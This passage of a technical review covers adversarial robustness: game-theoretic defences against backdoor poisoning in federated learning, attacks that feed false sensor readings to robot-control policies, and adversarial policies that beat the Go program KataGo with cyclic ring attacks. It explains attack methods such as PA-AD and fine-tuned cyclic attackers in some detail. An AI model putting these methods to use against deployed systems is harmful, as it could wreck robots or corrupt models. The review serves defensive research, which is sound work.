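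Other game-theoretic work models the contest differently. *StratFL* (2026) computes a best response for the server and an approximate one for a covert attacker, because the attacker's exact gradient is cumbersome to compute. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) assumes that both sides move simultaneously. The server chooses how strictly to penalise suspicious updates, while each malicious device chooses how heavily to poison. At the equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the server is as strict as possible and full poisoning is no longer worthwhile. Assuming simultaneous moves suits an attacker who cannot study the server's rule before acting, but it is less cautious than Li and colleagues' model. Xie et al., in *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning*, allow for a well-informed attacker and use simulation to prevent it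 from knowing everything about the defence.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that none of the robust aggregation rules it tested could reliably stop attackers who optimise their triggers. The median and the trimmed mean also failed against attackers who contribute in many rounds. This matters for Li and colleagues' defence, which can adjust the trimmed mean but cannot replace it with a different kind of rule, so even a policy that chooses the best settings is limited by the methods it controls.

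*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) designed adaptive attacks against seven existing backdoor defences on CIFAR-10. It broke most of them with one or two malicious devices out of twenty (five to ten per cent), and the most resistant with four. The paper attributes the failures to defences that look only for unusually large updates or only for small ones, so an attacker who knows the method can choose the other size. Li and colleagues' default backdoor tests used five per cent malicious devices, but their two unseen adaptive attacks on MNIST were both untargeted. It therefore remains unclear how meta-SG would perform against a backdoor attacker who uses an unfamiliar method and has studied the defence.

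## Control policies that receive false sensor readings

Attackers in federated learning corrupt a model during training, but others feed false sensor readings to a policy that is already trained. Suppose a policy trained by reinforcement learning controls a walking robot. At every time step it receives sensor readings, such as joint angles and speeds, and turns them into motor commands. An attacker who sees the true state s gives the policy a false reading ŝ, in which each number differs from the true one by at most ε. The policy chooses its commands based on ŝ, but the robot carries them out from its true state s. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares this to an error in a car's GPS reading, which does not change where the car is.

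The limit on how much an attacker can change each sensor reading resembles the pixel limit for image classifiers, but a control policy's mistakes add up. A slightly wrong step may be harmless by itself but leave the robot in a position where the next false reading makes it fall. To mount the strongest attack, the attacker therefore has to respond to the robot's current state and plan ahead.

The problem would remain even with a better neural network. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world with a target and several traps, and computed the best policy exactly, without a network. An attacker who could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one made this policy run into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered its earlier readings and moves reached the target almost as well as if nobody had attacked.

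### Training against a learned attacker

When the policy is fixed, finding the best attack on it is a standard reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's action is the false reading, and its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to solve this problem for robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, scored 7,117 points per episode (one run of the task) after ordinary training. The strongest earlier attack cut this to 489, and the learned attack cut it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

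The ATLA defence trains the attacker and the policy in turns. Its most robust version also gives the policy a memory and penalises it for reacting very differently to similar readings. With this version, the HalfCheetah robot scored at least 4,806 points under each of six kinds of attack. Training against an older, weaker attack gave much less protection. Under the strongest of the six attacks, HalfCheetah scored 447 points after this training, and two of the other three robots scored lower than they did with no defence training.

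But the learned attacker was not the strongest possible. Its search is slow because it must choose a full set of false readings at every step, which is 111 numbers for the four-legged robot Ant. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) divided this work between two parts of an attack called PA-AD. A "director" learns which way to push the robot's motor commands, and an "actor" uses the policy's gradients to find the false readings that push them furthest that way. They also trained policies against PA-AD. The table gives Ant's average score per episode.

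| Training | No attack | Random noise | Zhang and colleagues' attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |
| **ATLA** | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,765 | 220 |
| **PA-ATLA (trained on PA-AD)** | 5,469 | 5,496 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

ATLA trained against the strongest attack known at the time, but it gave almost no protection against a stronger one developed later. PA-ATLA also protected against the older attack, about as well as ATLA did.

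Hopper, a one-legged robot, is an exception. The older, supposedly weaker attack was more effective against its PA-ATLA policy, which scored 1,529 under that attack and 2,521 under PA-AD.

### What worst-case training costs when attacks are mild

Without an attack, ATLA scored about 14% less than ordinary training on the two-legged Walker2d, 13% less on HalfCheetah and 6% less on Ant, but 4% more on Hopper. The losses are modest for the protection gained. These figures are for ATLA's best version, which also includes a memory and a smoothness penalty, so they don't isolate how much training against the worst case lowers the score.

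*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured the method without such additions. The score without an attack fell by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. The table shows Walker2d in more detail. The "action-changing" attack looks, without planning ahead, for the false reading that most alters the policy's commands. The last column gives the lowest score under any of six attacks.

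| Training for Walker2d | No attack | Random noise | Action-changing attack | Worst of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 336 |
| **Worst-case** | 2,095 | 1,815 | 1,944 | 1,270 |
| **BARPO** | 4,732 | 4,718 | 4,750 | 2,699 |

Worst-case training is worthwhile here only if the attacker is strong. Against noise or the action-changing attack, the ordinary policy scores more than twice as high as the worst-case-trained policy.

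BARPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains against an attacker that tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible, rather than minimise its reward. It also mixes in some ordinary training. Its results, in the third row, are more surprising, because training against this weaker attacker produced a policy that was better both without an attack and under the strongest one. The ordinary training does not explain the gain in robustness, because without it BARPO's worst score on Walker2d was 173% above that of worst-case training.

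Li and colleagues attribute the result to how the policy learns. Training improves a policy in small steps, and the strongest attacker makes many of the intermediate policies score so badly that learning gets stuck at a safe but weak one. In a toy problem, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way. The minimax argument shows which finished policy has the highest worst-case score, but training against the strongest attack may be a poor way to reach it.

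They also argue that robustness and ordinary performance need not conflict, since one policy can be best for both. Their proof assumes that a false reading never changes which action is best. That is plausible for a tiny error in a joint angle, but it fails in Zhang and colleagues' grid world, where the best move may be different in the neighbouring square.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) also weaken the training attacker in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They find that strong attacks can make learning fail, that the policy learns little from weak ones, and that the right strength varies from state to state. Their attacker therefore adjusts its strength so that the policy can still obtain a set share of the gap between the normal and the worst-case reward.

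### Exploitability and regret

Liu and colleagues change the goal as well as the training. Write J(π, ν) for the average total reward of policy π in an episode against attacker ν. Worst-case training tries to minimise exploitability, which is how far a policy's floor lies below the highest floor that any policy could have:

Expl(π) = max over π′ of [ min over ν of J(π′, ν) ] − min over ν of J(π, ν).

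A policy with zero exploitability may still do badly on a quiet day, so Liu and colleagues measure regret over T episodes. In episode t the defender uses policy πᵗ and the attacker uses νᵗ, and

Regret(T) = max over π of Σ [ J(π, νᵗ) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ) ].

Regret is the extra reward the defender would have received by using the best single policy from the start, given the attacks that occurred. In the earlier example of two spam filters, filter B has zero exploitability but adds 10 points of regret in every round without an attack.

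A defender wants regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this at a reasonable rate if regret is measured against every possible policy. Their example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps the robot must choose the right one of two actions. One wrong choice ruins the episode, and the reward comes only at the end. Without the attack, the robot could see after each step whether it had chosen correctly, so it would learn a 20-step combination after at most 20 failures. But the attacker always reports the same state, so a defender who doesn't already know the combination has to try whole sequences, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, of them.

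The result holds even if the attacker has only one false reading available in each state, but that reading must represent a very different situation. If ε is small and the robot behaves similarly in similar states, the proof may not apply, and Liu and colleagues leave that case open.

### A small set of policies

The PROTECTED defence avoids the problem by comparing its performance only with that of a few policies prepared during training. This set must be small enough to search quickly but varied enough to contain a good response to any attack.

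Policies that are never needed can be left out. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose that there are only two attackers, one weak and one strong, and four policies:

| Policy | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 100 | 20 |
| **Q** | 40 | 80 |
| **R** | 60 | 40 |
| **S** | 80 | 65 |

Choosing between P and Q by a fair coin toss averages 70 against the weak attack and 50 against the strong one. This beats R against both attacks, so R is dominated. No mixture of P and Q matches S on both, so S is worth keeping.

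PROTECTED finds such policies one at a time. It starts with the policy that scores highest under the easiest conditions, here P. It then repeatedly adds the policy with the largest advantage over the current set against some attacker. It first adds Q, which scores 60 points more than P under the strong attack, and then S, which beats the best mixture of P and Q by 12.5 points. The search stops when the best new policy would add less than a chosen amount, δ.

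A new policy and an attacker train together, and the attacker looks for conditions in which the new policy most outperforms the existing set of policies. It therefore exposes gaps in the set anywhere between no attack and the strongest one, rather than always seeking the worst case.

Liu and colleagues prove that the search always ends, and that under mild conditions it finds a complete set with at most one more policy than necessary. But the number needed can be very large. In one of their examples, with only two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies leaves a gap of at least a quarter of a point against some attacker.

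### Reweighting the policies after deployment

Like the meta-Stackelberg defence, PROTECTED keeps adapting after deployment, but it changes only how often it uses each finished policy. It treats the K policies as the arms of a row of slot machines and applies a standard bandit algorithm called EXP3:

1. Give every policy the same probability.
2. Draw one policy at random and use it for a whole episode.
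3. Divide the total reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, and add the result to the policy's running score.
4. Raise the probabilities of policies with high scores and lower the others, then return to step 2.

The division in step 3 corrects for how often the algorithm tries each policy. If a policy with probability 0.2 earns 60 points, its score rises by 300. It gets this credit in only one episode in five, so it still averages 60 per episode.

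If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode of H steps can earn at most H. The expected average regret against the best policy in the set is then at most

2H√(K log K / T).

For K = 5, K log K is about 8.05. After 1,000 episodes the bound is 2H√(0.00805), or about 0.18H. After 100,000 episodes it is about 0.018H, so cutting the bound on average loss to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes. The bound for all policies is larger by the set's gap, which is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it.

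This guarantee offers very little to a system that can tolerate only a few attacked episodes. During the first 32 episodes, the bound exceeds H, the largest possible loss. A delivery drone that flies once a day would need almost three years to reach 1,000 episodes, and the guarantee would still allow an average loss of 18% of the maximum reward. The total allowed loss also keeps growing, from about 179H after 1,000 episodes to 1,794H after 100,000.

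Actual learning can be much faster than the bound. In Liu and colleagues' tests against unknown but unchanging attackers, PROTECTED found its best policy within 800 episodes. Running that many episodes is easy in a simulator or a video game, but hardly acceptable if a bad episode destroys the robot. Starting with equal probabilities adds to the risk, because some policies in the set were chosen for mild conditions. With five policies, the one best suited to no attack controls about a fifth of the early episodes, even if the attacker is already at full strength.

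### Results on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested a set of five policies on the same four MuJoCo robots. The table compares this set with PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO. WocaR-PPO, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), estimates the worst-case reward without training an attacker. Robust SARSA is a hand-designed attack that plans less well than the two learned attacks.

| Robot and defence | No attack | Random noise | Robust SARSA | Zhang and colleagues' attacker | PA-AD |
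|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper:** PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,325 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 | 3,633 | 3,277 | 2,390 | 2,579 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 | 3,653 | 3,332 | 2,526 | 2,896 |
| **Walker2d:** PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,129 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,156 | 4,244 | 4,093 | 3,770 | 2,722 |
| PROTECTED | 6,319 | 6,309 | 5,916 | 6,085 | 5,803 |
| **HalfCheetah:** PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 6,215 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
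| WocaR-PPO | 6,032 | 5,969 | 5,319 | 5,365 | 4,269 |
| PROTECTED | 7,095 | 6,297 | 5,457 | 5,089 | 4,411 |
| **Ant:** PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,596 | 5,558 | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | 5,769 | 5,630 | 4,683 | 4,524 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the highest score in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Many of its leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small compared with the variation between episodes, but those on Walker2d are very large. A later table in the same paper lists PROTECTED's score for Walker2d under PA-AD as 4,239 instead of 5,803. The lower score and its standard deviation both match WocaR-PPO's best run, so it is probably a copying error. Even 4,239 would beat the baselines in this table.

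PROTECTED leads under PA-AD even though the baselines trained for the worst case and it did not. Liu and colleagues suspect that the baselines often get stuck during training, much as Li and colleagues later described. The scores under PA-AD support this. They come from the median of 21 trained agents, and when Liu and colleagues compared the best agents instead, WocaR-PPO beat PROTECTED on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Worst-case training can evidently find very robust policies, but less reliably than PROTECTED does.

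PROTECTED also receives reward feedback during the test, which a single fixed policy cannot use. To check whether this alone explained the gains, Liu and colleagues put ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO into one set and used EXP3 to choose among them. This combined defence scored 3,246 on Ant under PA-AD, compared with 4,312 for PROTECTED, so it matters how the policies in the set are chosen. Three policies were enough to beat the baselines, and seven did better than five. Training PROTECTED took about twice as long as training the baselines.

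In the Ant tests, the changing attackers switched between PA-AD and no attack. Some switched at regular intervals, and others switched with a probability between 20% and 80% every 50 episodes. PROTECTED earned a higher average reward than PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO in all these tests, and its lead grew as switching became more frequent.

These results cover an attacker who knows the set of policies, because Liu and colleagues trained the attacks to hurt whichever policy in the set coped best. The tests include attacks that respond to the robot's state, but no attacker watched how PROTECTED's probabilities changed as it learned and timed its moves accordingly. The switching attackers followed a schedule or a random draw.

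### Misleading a defence that learns

One argument for a fixed worst-case policy is that an attacker can manipulate the feedback an adaptive defence relies on. The attacker can wait until the defence shifts towards a fragile policy, attack until it adapts, and then wait again. A fixed policy avoids this problem because it doesn't change in response to feedback.

Low regret does not rule out this kind of damage. Suppose a fragile policy scores 100 per episode without an attack and 0 under attack, while a robust policy scores 90 and 80. After 1,000 episodes without an attack, the attacker attacks in 20. The fragile policy's total is 100,000 and the robust policy's is 91,600, so a defender who used the fragile policy throughout has no regret, despite failing in every attacked episode. If a failure means a wrecked robot, the reward has to reflect that damage. The robust policy would then have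 lower regret, but the wider range of rewards would also loosen the EXP3 bound.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) works through a security patrol example in which an adversary chooses the types and intensities of attack so that a defender who relies on past observations keeps choosing badly. The defender's regret then grows in proportion to time. "Follow the leader", which always picks whatever has worked best so far, is vulnerable to this attack. EXP3 is less vulnerable because it chooses at random, and its regret bound holds for any sequence of attacks fixed in advance.

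Liu and colleagues' regret compares the defender's policy with another policy facing the same attacks, but an attacker who reacts to the defender might have attacked that other policy differently. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) instead uses policy regret, which compares the defender with a policy used from the start, against the attacks that policy would have provoked. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against an attacker with unlimited memory. If the attacker reacts smoothly, and only to the defender's last few policies, Arora proves that average policy regret can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps each policy for a long stretch so that the attacker's response has time to settle. PROTECTED draws a new policy for every episode and has no such guarantee.

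*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a different defence against changing attacks, for a drone that must avoid moving obstacles. The defence switches between several robust policies prepared in advance, using a bandit algorithm that gradually discounts old feedback. In simulation, the drone flew shorter routes and had more conflict-free flights than with fixed robust policies, even when the attacker falsified its sensor data. Discounting helps the defence detect a new attack sooner, but it presumably also lets a recent lull in attacks have more influence on which policy it chooses. The tests did not include an attacker who exploited this.

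The objection about time is harder to answer. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, point out that PROTECTED adapts only between episodes and needs some 800 complete runs against the attacker. For a self-driving car, they write, adapting "after a catastrophe is not acceptable". They also consider pure worst-case training too cautious when nobody attacks. Their policy estimates at every step which true states could have produced the current reading, and learns to avoid situations in which a false reading would be harmful, so it can respond within the first episode.

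Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, examined which part of a related defence makes it robust. The defence tracks every state that fits the readings so far and picks the action with the best worst-case value across those states. It normally uses this rule both in training and when choosing actions. In two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the robustness came from using the rule to choose actions. Training on attacked data without the rule did about as well as ordinary training. The rule needs no attacked episodes to learn from, but it takes extra computation at every step and can still be too cautious when there is no attacker.

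## Go programs trained against opponents that exploit them

Falsifying a robot's sensor readings takes access that most people don't have, but an attacker can beat a Go program far stronger than any human by playing only legal moves. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group from the board.

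KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree. KataGo trains by playing against itself (self-play), and the network learns to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred.

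Self-play resembles worst-case training because the program always faces an opponent as good as itself. Idealised versions converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a game like Go. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that real self-play can fall far short of that ideal.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker from scratch against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It first played early versions of KataGo that did not search, then stronger ones as it began to win. During its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker was therefore both defence-aware and state-responsive.

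The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Wang and colleagues then repeated the attacker's training against the patched version and found a very different weakness.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes one game in which this took more than 100 moves. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring, when the game is already lost. A human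 amateur can nearly always avoid this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

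The attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, but people can copy its method. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable.

### Why Go should be an easy case

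In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable setting for defence. Go programs were already far better than people, unlike many image classifiers and language models. The attacker can choose only among a few hundred legal moves each turn, and there is no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. The cyclic attack was also a clear first target, because people can quickly learn to recognise and stop it.

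Go also meets most conditions of the minimax argument exactly. The rules define the attack class, one player's win is the other's loss, and the defender's network stays unchanged during the match. The condition most in doubt is that the training attack comes close to the best response, so Go is a good place to see what happens when only that condition fails.

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's creator, David Wu, added a defence to the program's main training run in December 2022. In 0.08% of self-play games, KataGo started from a hand-made position in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other dangerous positions. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training.

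The defence stopped the original attacker completely. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker by continuing its training against the defended program. This took 8% of the computing used to train the defence and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. The new attacker still used a cyclic attack, with only slight changes.

The next table follows this contest over two years. Each attacker after the first had trained against the KataGo network in its row.

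| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2022, no defence** | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| **May 2023** | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| **December 2023** | "Continuous" cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| **May 2024** | "Big" cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% |

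The win rate at 4,096 visits rises from 2023 to 2024, but this doesn't mean that the defence was getting worse, because some attackers came closer to the best response than others. When Tseng and colleagues tried the big attacker on the December 2023 network, it won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous attacker, which had trained against that network. The big attacker had also needed only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), compared with 1,098. A defender who had measured KataGo's floor with the continuous attacker would have overestimated it.

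By May 2024, KataGo had used an estimated 41,511 GPU-days. More than half of these came before the defence began, and most of the rest went on ordinary games, so an attack's computing looks smaller compared with this total than with the defence alone. But attackers can build on earlier work. The big attacker's total of 3,671 GPU-days, about 9% of KataGo's, included 3,378 spent on its predecessors.

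The gift attack exposed a new kind of weakness. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer reported, in a discussion of the project summary *Beyond the Board*, that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the version of the rule. The rule almost never matters in normal games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

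Adversarial training probably did not create this weakness. The developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, although the gift attacker won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even at four visits. The attacker seems to have become so specialised that it could steer only the newer networks into those positions.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift and continuous attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the continuous attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. KataGo had again learned to stop the attacks it was trained on, but the big attacker soon found another version of the attack.

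### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In their second defence, iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues made attacker and defender train in turns. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Freeze the attacker and train the defender. The defender plays 18% of its games against the attacker and 82% against itself, until its win rate against the attacker stops improving.
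2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker. The defender starts with little search and gets more as the attacker improves. Training stops when the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used its computing budget.

Self-play games preserve the defender's ordinary skill. Each one yields twice as much training data as a game against the attacker, because the defender learns only from its own moves and in self-play it plays both sides. About 90% of the data came from self-play. In earlier trials, a share of 80% or less often made the program much weaker at normal Go, while a share of 95% or more slowed its learning against the attacker.

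The table shows the computing used in each round and the most search that the attacker faced in training.

| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Most visits faced by attacker | Why the attacker's training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Games had become slow |
| **2** | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Games had become slow |
| **3** | 10 | 273 | 256 | It won 75% of games |
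| **4** | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Progress was slow |
| **5** | 12 | 862 | 32 | Progress was slow |
| **6** | 38 | 304 | 16 | Training budget |
| **7** | 20 | 491 | 64 | Training budget, extended after late progress |
| **8** | 32 | 308 | 16 | Training budget |
| **9** | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Final, longer run |

Over the nine rounds, the attackers used about 18 times as much computing as the defenders. Finding a new attacker took much more computing than learning to beat a known one. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the attacker against the finished defender with very little search, as they did in later rounds.

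Every attacker used a ring, but the details varied from one attacker to the next. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth began by claiming an area of their own and letting the defender invade it, which cut off the inner group. The ninth tended to form a small diamond of stones. These differences hardly matter to a person who understands the attack, because the same reply beats every version.

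Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier attackers as well. With very little search, the defenders remained vulnerable throughout.

No defender trained against the ninth attacker, so it served as a test of the final defence. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers against the final defender without using the intermediate defenders. They named one after "atari", the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. The other stalls by passing at the start of the game. The next table gives each attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's total, including the compute used to train any earlier attackers it started from.

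| Attacker | Training cost | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ninth attacker** | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| **Atari attacker** | under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| **Stalling attacker** | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The atari attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered rings, but it still found a cyclic attack. Even without search, it won 13% of games against a defender using 512 visits, so its success did not come from searching more than the defender.

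Training made the final defender somewhat weaker. It lost 66% of games to the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, and its estimated rating was 107 points lower. That rating was still more than 1,000 points above the highest any human had reached.

### Protection against past and new attacks

In the ninth round, the defender won about 97% of its training games against the eighth attacker, using 300 visits. Against the ninth attacker it won only about 41%, even with 4,096 visits. The eighth attacker was far from the best response to the defender, so the 97% was little evidence of the defender's worst-case win rate. Both attackers played legal Go, so the difference can't come from an attack outside the threat model.

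Later defenders were still protected against earlier attacks, partly because their training data included games from all previous rounds, which Tseng and colleagues had not planned. Image classifiers also needed continued training on old attacks to keep their protection. The attackers' data from one round, by contrast, dropped out of use during the next, but later attackers could still beat earlier defenders.

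The results are less clear for attacks that were new to a defender but tuned to a different program. The continuous attacker had trained only against KataGo's main networks, and none of the nine defenders had faced it before. Resistance to it still rose steadily across the first four defenders, and it won only 5% of games against the ninth. So some protection extended to unfamiliar cyclic attacks. That protection failed once an attacker could train against the defender itself, even if the attacker used the same basic idea.

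This explains why a test with a held-out attack can still be too easy. When anyone can download a defence and play against it, as with KataGo, the more relevant test is one that lets the attacker train again.

The experiment doesn't show that iterated training must fail, because a larger budget for the attackers might have produced a better defence. In rounds five to eight, the attackers never trained against a defender with more than 64 visits, and three of them did poorly once the defender had 16 or more. The next defenders therefore trained against fairly weak opponents, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that this taught them much.

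### Is any attack strongest against every defence?

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no choice is best against every opponent. Game theorists call this pattern a cycle among strategies, which is unrelated to a ring of stones in Go. A player who always trains against the latest opponent may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without lasting progress. Choosing each with probability 1/3 avoids this, because no reply can then win more often than it loses.

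Wang and colleagues found a cycle of this sort in Go. Their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. This was surprising because earlier research had argued that such cycles matter less as players improve, so that stronger players beat weaker ones.

Tseng and colleagues made every attacker play every defender to test whether later defenders had become vulnerable again to old attacks. The results mostly show steady progress over the nine rounds, with later defenders beating earlier attackers and later attackers beating earlier defenders. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their own defenders when those defenders used 16 or more visits, but the ninth attacker succeeded against all of them. This makes it more likely that the three attackers were weak than that their opponents were unusually robust.

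A wider comparison does reveal cycles. The table combines results from two attackers and two defended programs that trained separately.

| | KataGo, December 2023 | Final defender after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous attacker** | 65% wins at 4,096 visits | 5% wins |
| **Atari attacker** | 4% wins at 256 visits | 81% wins at 512 visits |

The continuous attacker beats the December 2023 KataGo, which beats the atari attacker. The atari attacker beats the final defender, which beats the continuous attacker. The visit counts differ, but the gaps are far too large for this to explain the pattern. Each attack is strong against one defence and weak against the other, so neither is stronger in general.

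The ninth attacker comes closest to working against every opponent. It won 66% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 256 visits, although it had never trained against that network. At 4,096 visits it won only 36%, while the continuous attacker won 65%. A defender who chose the ninth attacker as the strongest known attack would have missed one that was more damaging to that network.

Cycles do not invalidate the minimax argument, because every defence still has a best response. But they do mean that a defender cannot rank attacks once and train only on the top one, which is another reason to search for attacks again after each change to the defence.

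### Why KataGo misjudges rings

One possible cause was KataGo's use of a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* explained that a network could pass counts of liberties from stone to stone, which would work in more than 99.9% of cases. In a ring of stones, the count can travel round and include the same liberties again. The commenter was more than 70% confident that a mechanism of this kind, together with a shortage of examples, explained the problem.

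Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability to cyclic attacks, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

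In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original cyclic attacker succeeded in 23.91% of games against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. However, no attacker trained against the new network, and similar gains disappeared in Tseng and colleagues' experiments once an attacker could train against the defence.

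Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would choose. KataGo's developer adds that rings take an enormous number of forms, depending on their size, the state of the group inside, the liberties on each side and other factors. Self-play covers similar fights in normal groups reasonably well, but what the program learns from them does not transfer well enough to rings. An attacker that finds one or two weak forms has no incentive to look for others, so each round of training fixes only a small part of the problem.

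### How much harder the attacks became

The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned attacker needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate than the original did against the undefended program. They thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical. The continuous attacker built almost the same shape inside every ring, which suggests that fewer forms of the attack still worked. A Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attacker's method against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits. But the same expert beat that network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the big attacker's method.

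Search protected the final defender considerably better against the atari and stalling attackers, whose win rates fell to about 5% at 4,096 visits. Relying on this would be risky, because such attackers can improve suddenly during training. The original cyclic attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The ninth attacker trained against at most 512 visits of search and still won 42% of games against 65,536.

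Tseng and colleagues make two main proposals. The first is to develop faster methods of finding varied attacks, since the attackers used most of the computation in their experiment. The second is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a population of opponents or aim more directly at a Nash equilibrium. They also suggest letting the defender update itself while an attacker is still learning, instead of assuming, as is usual, that a deployed program stays fixed.

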